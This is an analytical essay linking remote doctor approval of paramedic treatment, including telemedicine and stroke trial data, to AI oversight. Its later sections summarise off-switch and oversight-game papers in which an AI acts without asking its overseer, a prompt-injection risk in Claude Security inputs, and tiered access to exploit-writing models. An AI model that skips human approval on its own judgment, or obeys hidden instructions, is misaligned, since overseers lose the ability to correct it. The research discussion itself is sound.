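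In *Telemedical support for prehospital emergency medical service in severe emergencies* (Kowark, Felzen and colleagues, 2023), dispatch software randomly assigned 3,531 patients over about a year to either a crew that could call a remote doctor or a crew accompanied by a doctor. The patients had emergencies such as suspected heart attacks and strokes. The main outcome was a set of four complications: an allergic reaction, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, breathing failure, and cardiac arrest within 24 hours. A committee that did not know each patient's group judged whether the type of care might have caused the complication.

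One complication was attributed to the remote service and none to the doctors on scene. The remote service was statistically non-inferior to having a doctor on scene, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, which was 15 extra complications per 1,000 patients. The result made more than about 5 extra complications per 1,000 unlikely.

Kowark and colleagues had expected complications in 2% of patients, or more than 30 in each group. Only one occurred in the whole trial, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well either service handles complications. The trial also excluded patients in immediate danger of death, such as those in cardiac arrest, because they might need hands-on treatment from a doctor. The committee relied on records written by the crews and doctors, so it may not have learned of some complications.

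Crews decided that 58% of the patients assigned to the remote service did not need a remote doctor, and so did not consult one. The single complication happened to one of these patients. The crew left dangerously high blood pressure untreated, contrary to the guidelines, and the patient bled into the brain and went into cardiac arrest. As with the missed heart attacks in South Devon, a remote doctor could not correct the mistake because the crew had not raised the case.

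When crews did call, remote doctors recorded whether the patient had allergies in 89% of cases, compared with 61% for doctors on scene, and their patients were more likely to have an ECG (94% against 83%). Kowark and colleagues attribute this to the guidelines and checklists on the remote doctor's screen. Crews chose which patients to call about, so this part of the comparison was not randomised. Across all patients, those assigned to the remote service were less likely to have an ECG than those assigned a doctor on scene.

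The two results are compatible because the trial compares a remote doctor with one at the bedside, whereas the New Zealand comparison was between a remote doctor and no doctor. A remote doctor who can see live video and vital signs may be about as good as one on scene for most patients, but a well-trained crew may need neither for a narrow task with a strict protocol.

Aachen's record before the trial points the same way. Felzen, Beckers and colleagues (2019), in *Utilization, Safety, and Technical Performance of a Telemedicine System for Prehospital Emergency*, reviewed 6,265 remote consultations over three years and found six adverse events. In one, a patient received the wrong drug because two German brand names, Bronchospasmin and Buscopan, sound alike, but came to no harm. Felzen and colleagues argue that the same mix-up could have happened with a doctor present, although a voice link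 is unlikely to reduce the risk. They found the events by searching the remote doctors' notes for certain words and drugs, so the true number is probably higher.

An earlier German study, *Treatment of Acute Coronary Syndrome by Telemedically Supported Paramedics Compared With Physician-Based* (Brokmann, Conrad and colleagues, 2016), followed 39 patients with suspected heart attacks whose crews gave aspirin, heparin and morphine on a remote doctor's orders. None had complications, but with so few patients the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

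Aachen's technology was much more reliable than New Zealand's. The whole system failed in only 0.3% of the consultations that doctors assessed. ECG transmission failed in 1.7% of them, but crews sent an ECG in fewer than half of consultations, so the failure rate per ECG was perhaps twice that. Crews had a backup mobile phone and could send a photograph of the trace if normal transmission failed.

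Prehospital thrombolysis is most valuable far from a hospital, where a remote doctor is also hardest to reach. *Pre-Hospital ECG E-Transmission for Patients with Suspected Myocardial Infarction in the Highlands* (Rushworth, Bloe and colleagues, 2014) examines a Scottish service in which paramedics and family doctors sent ECGs to nurses in a cardiac unit. Almost all the staff interviewed mentioned poor signals. Use of the service ranged from 12 transmissions per 10,000 people in one remote area to 95 in another part of the Highlands, although some remote crews may have driven patients to the nearest hospital instead.

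A second opinion is worth more when it draws on different information, and the Scottish nurses had access to the patient's records, which the crew lacked. A paramedic told Rushworth and colleagues that the nurses could compare a strange-looking ECG with earlier ones and see that it was normal for that patient.

### When is approval worth the delay?

Approval is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes. Suppose a crew wants to treat 1,000 patients, and define:

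- e: the share of these decisions that are wrong
- c: the share of the wrong decisions that the doctor stops
- H: the harm done by a wrong injection
- d: the delay caused by the call, in hours
- b: the benefit of getting the drug one hour earlier
- f: the share of patients for whom the link fails
- T: the extra hours those patients wait to get the drug in hospital

Approval then pays when

e × c × H > (1 − f) × d × b + f × T × b

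The left side is the harm that the doctor prevents. The right side is the harm from delay when the crew reaches the doctor and the harm from a failed connection when it doesn't.

When the link to the remote doctor fails, the patient loses only the benefit of early treatment, because the hospital can still give the drug later. Based on the estimate from the six randomised trials, an hour's delay results in about 16 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

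The old New Zealand system had a delay of 22 minutes, a failure rate of 22% and an extra hour's wait when the link failed. For every 1,000 patients, the delay causes 4.6 deaths (0.78 × 22/60 × 16) and link failures cause 3.5 (0.22 × 1 × 16), a total of 8.1. With a four-minute call and Aachen's failure rate of 0.3%, the total falls to 1.1, nearly all of it from the delay.

The New Zealand crews were wrong in 38 of every 1,000 injections they gave on their own authority. In eastern England the rate was about 12 per 1,000, although those crews had a clinical support system, according to Khan and colleagues. At Queensland's 1% risk of stroke, even a doctor who stopped all 38 mistakes would prevent only about 0.4 strokes per 1,000 injections. If a stroke is considered as bad as a death, approval does more harm than good in both systems.

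This conclusion depends on some uncertain numbers. The table shows how many wrong injections per 1,000 the doctor would have to stop for approval to break even. One case uses the much lower estimate of b from pooled hospital data. Another assumes that 5% of wrong injections cause serious harm, roughly the rate if you count major bleeding as well as strokes.

| Remote link | Lives saved per 1,000 by treating an hour sooner | Lives lost to approval per 1,000 | Wrong injections to stop if 1% cause serious harm | Wrong injections to stop if 5% do |
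|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old New Zealand system | 16 | 8.1 | 810 | 162 |
| Old New Zealand system | 1.6 | 0.8 | 81 | 16 |
| Four-minute call, Aachen's failure rate | 16 | 1.1 | 110 | 22 |
| Four-minute call, Aachen's failure rate | 1.6 | 0.1 | 11 | 2 |

With crews making 12 to 38 mistakes per 1,000, the old New Zealand system could be justified only on the low estimate of b and the high estimate of harm. A system with a good link is more likely to be justified. With b at 16, it might break even if the doctor stops more than half of the 38 mistakes and wrong injections are as dangerous as the last column assumes. They could well be that dangerous, because a patient treated by mistake may have a torn aorta or another condition that makes bleeding more likely.

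The doctor's catch rate, c, is the least certain number. In New Zealand, six of the 96 injections that doctors approved were wrong, and nobody reported how many wrong injections the doctors stopped. To measure c, researchers would have to record every refusal and then find out whether the patient had been having a heart attack.

The value of b may also be higher than 16. *Achieving the earliest possible reperfusion in patients with acute coronary syndrome*, a review article, cites randomised trials in which prehospital treatment cut the odds of dying in hospital by 54%, with a plausible range of 7% to 77%. If that estimate is closer to the truth, each minute spent on the phone does more harm than assumed in the table.

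The calculation so far assumes that the doctor can only veto treatment, but a doctor who reads every ECG can also find heart attacks the crew missed. In South Devon, the doctors would have found about 22 more heart attacks than the crews did, but they would also have raised about 16 more false alarms. Treating 22 patients 48 minutes sooner saves about 0.28 lives, while treating 16 people who do not need the drug causes about 0.16 strokes. Delaying treatment by four minutes for every STEMI patient the doctors identified loses 0.11 lives. Together, these harms leave almost no net gain. The result would be better if the checklist screened out some of the false alarms, or if the doctor read the ECG while the crew was still examining the patient.

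Better organisation can also reduce the delay. In *A pilot study on feasibility and hypothesis exploration*, a small randomised trial, remote staff took the important parts of the patient's history in advance by video, and the ambulance team spent 20 minutes on scene instead of 37. The trial did not test approval of a drug, but it suggests that remote help can save time if it replaces work the crew would otherwise do.

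### When the alternative is no treatment

All this assumes that the crew could give the drug without asking a doctor. In Queensland, only about 8% of operational paramedics hold a grade that allows this. If lower-grade paramedics don't call, the patient often has to wait for treatment in hospital. If that takes an extra hour, the delay from a call over a good link still leads to about one more death per 1,000 patients, but the call allows early treatment that saves about 16.

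Queensland Ambulance Service gave the lower grade access to phone support, completing the change across the state in early 2016. The share of identified STEMI patients who received the drug or a direct referral for angioplasty rose from 48% in 2008–15 to 68% in 2016–18 (Queensland Ambulance Service, 2019). The service attributes the increase to the new programme.

However, almost all of the increase came from angioplasty referrals. The share of patients given the drug barely changed, from 13.5% to 13.6% across the state and from 26% to 29% in regional areas. Other improvements over those years may have contributed to the rise in referrals. Phone support can accompany much wider access to treatment, but these figures are weak evidence that it led to more thrombolysis.

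Over the whole period, the median time from the first ECG showing a STEMI to the injection was 20 minutes. It was 24 minutes in remote areas, and Queensland Ambulance Service lists the wait for phone support among the possible reasons. So requiring approval may be a sensible way to start a programme, and a service can drop the requirement as crews gain experience, roughly as New Zealand did.

The inequality gives a different answer for many uses of AI. The water company's technicians can usually wait a day before they scan their control systems for security holes, so delay does little harm, but a wrong approval could help an attacker cut off a town's water. Suppose a day's wait costs an honest operator £100 and one successful attack costs £1 million. Approval would then cover the cost of the delays if it stopped one attack in every 10,000 requests, before counting the reviewer's wages. During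 an attack, the technicians may have only minutes to respond, so they should be able to act under standing instructions without waiting for approval.

High stakes alone do not make approval useful, because the formula multiplies H by c. If the reviewer cannot tell an attacker's request from an honest one, c is close to zero, and the approval step delays honest operators while stopping almost no attackers.

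## What goes wrong when the remote supervisor sees only part of the patient's condition?

A doctor on the phone can make a sound decision about a STEMI because the crew can send the ECG, which contains most of the information the decision needs. Stroke is harder because a drooping face, a weak arm and slurred speech can result from either a clot blocking an artery in the brain or an artery that has burst. A clot-dissolving drug can save a patient with a clot but kill one who is bleeding. Without a brain scan, a remote doctor would be guessing which it was, even with Aachen's live video and vital signs.

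The type of stroke is a hidden state, a fact the supervisor cannot observe but that determines whether an action helps or harms. Heart attack patients have hidden states too, such as a torn aorta or an old stroke they forget to mention, but the checklist screens out many of these. No checklist question can determine the type of a suspected stroke.

### Treating before anyone knows the diagnosis

The clearest measurement of a hidden state's effect comes from INTERACT4, a Chinese trial of a drug that lowers blood pressure. High pressure can make a bleed in the brain grow, so lowering it early should help patients with a bleed. The effect is harder to predict for patients with a clot, because the brain tissue around the blockage survives on whatever blood still reaches it. In *Blood Pressure Management Pre- and Post-Reperfusion in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Liu and Anderson (2025) explain that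 this flow can depend directly on the pressure in the rest of the body, so lowering the pressure may deprive the tissue of blood.

The trial's designers nevertheless hoped to help both groups. According to their published plan, *INTEnsive ambulance-delivered blood pressure Reduction in hyper-ACute stroke Trial (INTERACT4)*, patients with a clot might get their artery reopened sooner and have a lower risk of bleeding into the brain.

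*Intensive Ambulance-Delivered Blood-Pressure Reduction in Hyperacute Stroke* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 2,404 patients with arm weakness that suggested a stroke, a systolic pressure of at least 150, and symptoms that had begun within the past two hours. Half were randomly assigned to get an injection of a fast-acting drug in the ambulance, aimed at lowering their systolic pressure to between 130 and 140. Crews treated the other half only if their pressure was extremely high. On arrival at hospital, systolic pressure averaged 159 in the first group and 170 in the second.

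Hospital scans then showed that 43% of the patients had a bleed and 50% had a clot. About 6% had another condition, such as a migraine or a seizure. After 90 days, assessors who did not know each patient's treatment rated the patients on a seven-step scale from no symptoms to death. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means patients treated in the ambulance tended to do better on that scale, and a ratio above 1 means they tended to do worse.

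| Final diagnosis | Odds ratio for a worse outcome | Deaths within 90 days, treated in ambulance | Deaths within 90 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 0.75 | 24.3% | 30.8% |
| Clot | 1.30 | 22.5% | 17.1% |
| All patients | 1.00 | 22.5% | 22.6% |

If the estimates are taken at face value, the treatment prevented 6.5 deaths per 100 patients with a bleed and caused 5.4 per 100 patients with a clot. Of every 1,000 patients treated in the ambulance, 433 have a bleed, and 28 fewer of them die. Another 500 have a clot, and 27 more of them die. The treatment appeared to have no effect overall because the large effects in the two groups nearly cancel out, leaving a net gain of one life per 1,000 patients, which is far too small for any trial to detect.

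Doctors staffed the ambulances in this trial, but the trial does not show how often they could have guessed the type of stroke, because treatment was assigned at random.

### How far to trust the split

The figures for bleeds and clots are subgroup results, which are less reliable than a trial's main result. Li and colleagues planned the comparison in advance, but it was one of ten, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. They warn against drawing causal conclusions from it. The figures are also imprecise, since a rough calculation from the death rates puts the benefit in bleeds anywhere from 1 to 12 fewer deaths per 100 patients, and the harm in clots from 1 to 10 more.

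Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Liu and Anderson estimate a one-in-a-thousand probability that a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance. Anderson helped lead the trial, so he is not neutral, but the biological explanation is plausible and consistent with the scans. *2025 update to European Stroke Organisation (ESO) guideline on blood pressure management* (Sandset, Palaiodimou and colleagues, 2026) reports that bleeds grew substantially in 11.5% of patients treated early and 17.3% of the others.

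Other trials cast more doubt on the benefit in bleeds. Two European trials, RIGHT-2 and MR ASAP, lowered blood pressure in the ambulance with a skin patch containing a different drug, and patients with bleeds seemed to do worse. In MR ASAP, 34% of patients with bleeds who were given the patch died within seven days, compared with 10% of those who were not, and the investigators stopped the trial early. These subgroups were also small. Sandset and colleagues suggest that the patch did worse because its dose is fixed, whereas the Chinese crews could adjust the injection to the patient's pressure. *Blood pressure management in acute intracerebral haemorrhage* cites a pooled analysis of 16 trials, most of whose patients started treatment later, in which lower pressure limited the growth of bleeds but did not improve patients' recovery overall.

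Lowering blood pressure before hospital therefore seems fairly likely to harm patients with clots. It may prevent fewer than 6.5 deaths per 100 patients with bleeds, and the benefit may depend on the drug. Sandset and colleagues advise against doing it routinely in suspected stroke.

### What a scan is worth

Suppose a share q of strokes are bleeds, and that treatment saves G lives per 1,000 patients with a bleed but causes L deaths per 1,000 patients with a clot. Without a scan, the crew can treat everyone or no one. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, treating everyone is better if q > L / (G + L). With G at 65 and L at 54, the threshold is 45%. In INTERACT4, 46.5% of the confirmed strokes were bleeds, which happens to be almost exactly the threshold, where the two choices lead to the same number of deaths.

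With a perfect scan, the crew would treat only the patients with bleeds. The scan's value is the number of extra lives this saves compared with the better of the two blind policies, treating everyone or treating no one. That number is the smaller of q × G (the lives saved by treatment among the bleeds) and (1 − q) × L (the lives lost by treatment among the clots). On the trial's figures, it is about 27 per 1,000 patients.

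Liu and Anderson put the share of strokes caused by clots at nearly 70% worldwide. If the other 30% are bleeds, treating everyone saves about 20 lives per 1,000 strokes but causes about 38 deaths, so without a scan it is better to treat no one. A scan would let the crew treat only the patients with clots and save those 20 lives. Scans are most useful when the crew is least sure whether to treat, so they add little when nearly all patients have the same type of stroke.

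The scan is also useful for this decision only if lowering blood pressure helps patients with bleeds and harms those with clots. If it turned out to harm both groups, the crew should withhold the blood pressure drug whatever the scan showed. Thrombolysis doesn't raise this doubt, because the drug that treats a clot makes a bleed worse.

An imperfect test can capture much of the benefit of a perfect scan. *Prehospital intensive blood pressure management in intracerebral hemorrhage* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes blood tests for proteins that help distinguish a bleed from a clot, although cost, logistics and training still limit their use in ambulances. If such a test were right 90% of the time for both types, then among 1,000 patients like those in the trial, crews would save 25 lives among patients with bleeds and lose about 3 among patients with clots whom they treated by mistake.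 The net gain of 22 or 23 lives is most of what a perfect scan would achieve. One would want a more accurate test before giving a clot-dissolving drug, since a single mistake can be fatal.

### Putting the scanner in the ambulance

A mobile stroke unit is an ambulance with a CT scanner, a small laboratory and a link to hospital specialists. *Bringing the Hospital to the Patient*, an early report on the idea, describes two patients who show why it is useful. Scans showed a blocked artery in one, who got a clot-dissolving drug on the spot, and a bleed in the other, whose blood pressure the team immediately began to treat. The team reached each decision about 35 minutes after the emergency call.

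*Pre-hospital triage of suspected acute stroke patients in a mobile stroke unit* describes a vehicle in rural Alberta that sends its CT images to a neurologist at a university hospital. The neurologist reviews them in real time and assesses the patient over a video link. The vehicle carries a doctor training in stroke care, a scanner technologist, a nurse and two paramedics, so a "remote" service may still have a good deal of expertise at the scene.

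*A topical review of the feasibility and reliability of ambulance-based telestroke* (Chapman, Madu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in Houston by Wu and colleagues, in which a neurologist on board the vehicle and another on a video link assessed the same 174 patients. They agreed on treatment in 88% of cases, which means they would have treated about 21 patients differently. The agreement rate does not show which neurologist was right, and two neurologists at the same bedside would presumably disagree about some patients too.

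Albakr, Alqahtani and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment first, transport second*, pooled ten studies that compared mobile stroke units with ordinary ambulances. Patients in the mobile units got the clot-dissolving drug 24.7 minutes sooner than patients in ordinary ambulances when the neurologist was on board, and 27 minutes sooner when the neurologist was remote. The two arrangements did not differ significantly in bleeding inside the skull or in deaths.

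This evidence is weaker than it sounds. None of the ten studies compared the two arrangements directly, and the figures for time to treatment come from three studies of one arrangement and two of the other. Given the margins of error, the remote service could be anywhere from about 10 minutes slower to 15 minutes faster. Albakr and colleagues rated all ten studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias. Still, they found no sign that moving the neurologist to a distant hospital did harm, probably because both arrangements include the scanner. A neurologist can read the images anywhere with a good connection.

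The connection used to be a serious obstacle. Chapman and colleagues cite a Berlin study on an older mobile network in which 60% of simulated consultations failed because of poor or missing sound and pictures. In Houston, on a faster network, major technical problems affected 2%. Liu and colleagues point out that the vehicles are now the bigger constraint, because they are expensive to buy and run and cannot reach everyone.

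### When should the person on the scene ask?

In the situations discussed so far, the crew and the doctor have mostly lacked the same fact. Often, though, each knows something the other does not, which makes it less obvious who should decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for an AI assistant and a human supervisor, but the mathematics would be the same for a paramedic and a doctor.

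Garber and colleagues start from an earlier model, the Off-Switch Game, in which an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch it off. The AI's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. The human has all the AI's information and also knows her own preferences, so waiting is always at least as good as the other two options. They change one assumption in this model, so that the human and the AI each see only part of the situation.

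In their main example, an AI assistant has a piece of code that should delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but not which version the code suits. The AI knows which version the code suits, but not which one she has. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the following payoffs for both the human and the AI, and not running it has a payoff of 0.

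| Human's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the human knows only her version number when she decides. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she approves. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The human and the AI can do better if the AI runs old code without asking and waits for the human's decision only when the code is new. Running old code yields +3 or −1. When the code is new, the human refuses it on version 1.0, which gives 0, and approves it on version 2.0, which gives +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. This is the best they can do without talking to each other, and it requires the AI to act alone half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and the AI has no aims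 of its own.

If the AI could send the human its code, she could make every decision correctly and the average would rise to 2. A mobile stroke unit does this when it sends its scan to a neurologist. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human has all of its relevant information, and that it never needs to consult her if it has all of hers. The difficult cases are those in which each has relevant information that the other lacks.

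### Why a better-informed supervisor may hear less

Garber and colleagues show that an AI can, surprisingly, defer less as the human learns more. Their second example has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B.

| Human's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

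Suppose first that the human sees only whether her version starts with a 1 or a 2. The AI does best by always asking. She approves if she has version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which gives an average payoff of 6/6, or 1.

If the human can now see the full version number and the AI still always asks, she also approves on version 1.1, and the average rises to 7/6. But they can get 8/6 if the AI runs code A on its own and asks only about code B. She then knows that any request concerns code B, so she can refuse on version 1.0, where it would do the most damage, and approve on the other two. Seeing the full version number helps her most when she can also infer from a request which code it concerns, and she can do that only if the AI stops asking about everything.

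A doctor whose crews phone only about doubtful ECGs is in a similar position. She should treat each call as a warning, which she could not do if crews phoned about every patient. The number of requests for approval can fall when supervision improves, so it is a poor measure of safety. Garber and colleagues find the same perverse effect in other examples, where the AI asks for approval less often after it loses information or gains a limited way of sending messages.

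A supervisor may judge each request only on her own information and ignore the fact that she was asked. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who treats an AI's requests this way, and find that giving her more information sometimes makes the outcome worse for both her and the AI. A service whose crews call about only some patients should therefore tell its doctors what the crews have already decided on their own.

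The model makes strong assumptions: both sides want exactly the same thing, asking carries no penalty, the human is rational, the game lasts one round, and each side knows the rules and the possible payoffs. Garber and colleagues built their examples to prove that these effects can occur, and leave open how often they do in practice. They also caution that the payoff may not capture everything the human cares about, so an AI that acts alone to maximise it could still do something she would object to.

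### When asking has a cost

Phone calls to doctors do take time and effort, and an ambulance service handles thousands of cases. *The Oversight Game*, by Overman and Bayati (2025), models repeated decisions and accounts for this burden. At each step the AI either acts or asks, and at the same moment the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change the action only if the AI asks and she has chosen to oversee, so she cannot stop the AI if it acts without asking.

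Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, the human can safely let the AI decide when to ask. If the AI gains by acting in a situation where it used to ask, the human does not lose. The proof splits each side's long-run payoff into two parts:

AI's payoff = shared part + a part that depends only on the human's behaviour

Human's payoff = shared part + a part that depends only on the AI's behaviour

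When the AI changes its behaviour, the second part of its payoff stays the same, so any gain must come from a rise in the shared part. That rise also benefits the human, but the second part of her payoff could still fall. Overman and Bayati therefore also assume that she gets no separate benefit from being asked. This assumption may fail in an ambulance service, where doctors might use the calls to monitor a crew's skills.

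The experiments give both sides the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In a simple grid world, an unsafe step loses 50 points, while asking and overseeing lose 0.1 each. If oversight always prevents the unsafe step, asking is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%. The AI had learned its route before the experimenters added pools of lava along the way. After being trained on when to ask, it reached its goal without touching the lava, and both sides intervened in about 28% of steps.

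In a more realistic test, an AI agent carried out office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with ambiguous instructions. A second language model played the human. After training, the agent asked for help in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones.

These impressive figures come from a model that assumes both sides can see the full situation. The experimenters also marked the risky situations in advance and trained the agents with penalties based on those marks. The results show that AI agents can learn when to ask for help if they can see the danger. They provide little evidence about a case like INTERACT4, where a patient with a bleed and a patient with a clot may look the same but need opposite actions.

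### What more supervision cannot repair

A better link between the crew and the doctor helps when the crew can see something that the doctor cannot. Chapman and colleagues cite randomised trials in which doctors made more accurate decisions about thrombolysis for stroke by video than by telephone alone. Access to records helps when the crew lacks information that the doctor has.

Adding doctors does not help if neither the paramedic nor the remote doctor can observe whether a stroke is a bleed or a clot. Suppose a remote doctor without a scan had approved every second injection in INTERACT4. On the trial's figures, this would have prevented 14 deaths per 1,000 patients among the bleeds and caused 13.5 among the clots. If two such doctors had to agree, crews would treat fewer patients, but the mix of bleeds and clots would be the same. Symptoms may shift the odds a little, and a good doctor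 might use them better than a paramedic, but the service needs a test to do better than that. Without one, it has to wait until the patient reaches a scanner or choose a treatment that is safe for both types of stroke.

Neither game covers deliberate concealment, because both give the two sides closely matching interests. If an attacker sends an AI model the same request as the water company's technicians, the reviewer needs evidence that, like a scan, distinguishes the two cases, such as confirmation from the plant's owner through a separate channel.

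Reviewing the results afterwards helps only if the reviewer eventually learns the hidden fact. In INTERACT4, 267 patients died in the group treated early and 266 in the other, and serious adverse events were about equally common in both. An auditor with only those totals would have concluded that the treatment was harmless. Li and colleagues could see the opposing effects because nearly every patient later got a firm diagnosis in hospital. A developer that never learns which of its users were attackers has only the totals, and so could miss opposing effects in the same way.

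## On what terms do AI developers let others use their most capable models?

A developer that cannot tell attackers from honest technicians can still find out more about applicants before giving them access to a powerful model, and can offer them something less dangerous than the model itself. Anthropic and OpenAI now do both in cybersecurity, where people can use the same skills to find flaws and repair them or to find flaws and exploit them.

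### Use without possession

Both measures depend on the model staying on the developer's computers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this arrangement its name. AI developers were then debating which models and code to publish. Shevlane thought publication a poor means of control because, when a technology can both help and harm, it gives users either too little information to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers, for example, published a chatbot whose replies could be offensive but held back the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get no replies from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them unrestricted use of the chatbot.

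But a developer can also let others use a model's abilities without handing over the model. Shevlane divides the necessary controls into use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification controls, which stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. Developers can build use controls into the model or into the procedures around it, such as vetting. Customers of an online service have no copy of the model, so they can't remove its safeguards by retraining it, as anyone with a copy could. The developer can also monitor how customers use the service, cap the number of requests, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

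Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Other companies could build products on the model if their purpose was narrow enough. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have passed, but one that discussed any topic would not. A company could narrow its chatbot by putting a few sample exchanges before each question, including one in which the chatbot declined to discuss politics. This was a weak barrier because it relied on the model to follow the examples.

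### Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that the group was small because, as far as the company knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough to let defenders work.

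Anthropic has since widened access by opening three tiers to security professionals, as described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October. The company's ordinary models still block most cybersecurity work, although anyone can use them to review code or repair known flaws. The current rules, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, cover the Mythos models and recent versions of the less powerful Opus and Sonnet families.

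| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Attacking systems with the owner's permission to test them, and writing the tools to do so | The same kind of testing on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
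| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

For Defense Access, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and accept the terms, but neither has to prove any skill. An organisation must also attest that its users log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the codes its software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. Stricter login rules take effect on 15 December.

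Red Team Access does require such proof. A company's own testing team must name its leader, give its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. It must also show that its members hold professional certificates, have published research or given talks, or have written a test report, which they may redact. The company must document its wider security programme too, for instance with a recognised audit.

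An established testing firm needs just one of several credentials, such as professional accreditation or recent credit for reporting a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services, and supply a recent client reference or similar document. The standard is uneven, since reporting one flaw is much easier than earning an accreditation.

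All Red Team applicants must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access requires more device security, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Specialized Access applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain which tasks the Red Team tier blocks.

Some activities are prohibited in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, damage in the physical world, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", though this will mostly stop attackers who carelessly reveal their purpose.

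Anthropic may narrow or withdraw approved access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If a company using the API exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. A medical director can likewise suspend a paramedic's permission to practise, but the paramedic's colleagues can keep working.

### Serving customers who never touch the model

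Approval covers only an organisation's own security work. To serve customers, the organisation needs a second approval for each service or product, and a company officer must sign off on the application. Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements.

In a managed service, the approved firm's staff use the model and review the results, and the customer receives only the finished work. In a constrained product, customers use software that the firm has built on the model, but they cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for constrained products only for defensive work and only if it can keep records of their use. It does not yet accept applications for unconstrained products, which would let customers write their own instructions to the model. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

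According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), giving users direct access to the model is riskiest, because an attacker can try to steer it towards harm. A customer who can receive only a security alert or a patch (code that repairs a flaw) has much less opportunity to do this.

Anthropic itself sells a product of this kind. Claude Security searches a customer's code for security flaws and is still in beta for companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. It began running scans on Mythos 5 in August 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, now uses "a Claude Mythos model". Anthropic's *Claude Security* states that customers don't need approval under the Cyber Verification Program.

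A user connects up to eight code repositories. Claude reads them, describes who might attack the software and how, and scans for flaws. It tries to refute its findings before reporting them. Each finding includes its severity, the relevant lines of code, how an attack would work and guidance on a fix. To make the fix, the user opens a separate coding tool, which runs on whatever models the company can normally use. A person must review and approve every patch, but how much this review helps depends on how well that person can judge the patch.

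Users are only partly separated from the model. They can edit the description of likely attacks and add documents about their systems, which Claude considers when it decides what to report. An attacker could try to hide instructions in this text. The findings are also useful to an attacker because they explain how to exploit each flaw.

The terms forbid customers to scan code they do not own. For code on some hosting services, the technical requirement is an access token that can read it. Such a token does not prove that the user owns the code, so someone with stolen credentials might meet this requirement.

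Some defenders can get finished results without buying or running anything. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free periodic scans by the company's strongest models, which volunteer-run software projects can sign up for. Anthropic's earlier scans of important software found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. If the supplier has to check results before passing them on, the number of customers it can serve depends on how many experts it employs.

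### OpenAI's graded permissions

OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers above ordinary use. Daybreak Blue makes some general-purpose models less likely to refuse defensive work. Daybreak Red gives organisations specialised cybersecurity models for authorised attacks and for writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

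Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, pay for a subscription and log in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass a government ID check. Organisations describe their security work and what they want the models for. OpenAI makes these answers part of its contract, so it could presumably treat a false answer as a breach. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer than Anthropic's lists of certificates and documents. They include the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which gives OpenAI a lot of discretion.

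OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to the same request differ by level of access. The request was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused under ordinary access but wrote the exploit for a user with trusted access. It refused when that user then asked it to try the exploit on a live website. The specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complied with both requests and tested its method on a deliberately vulnerable practice system.

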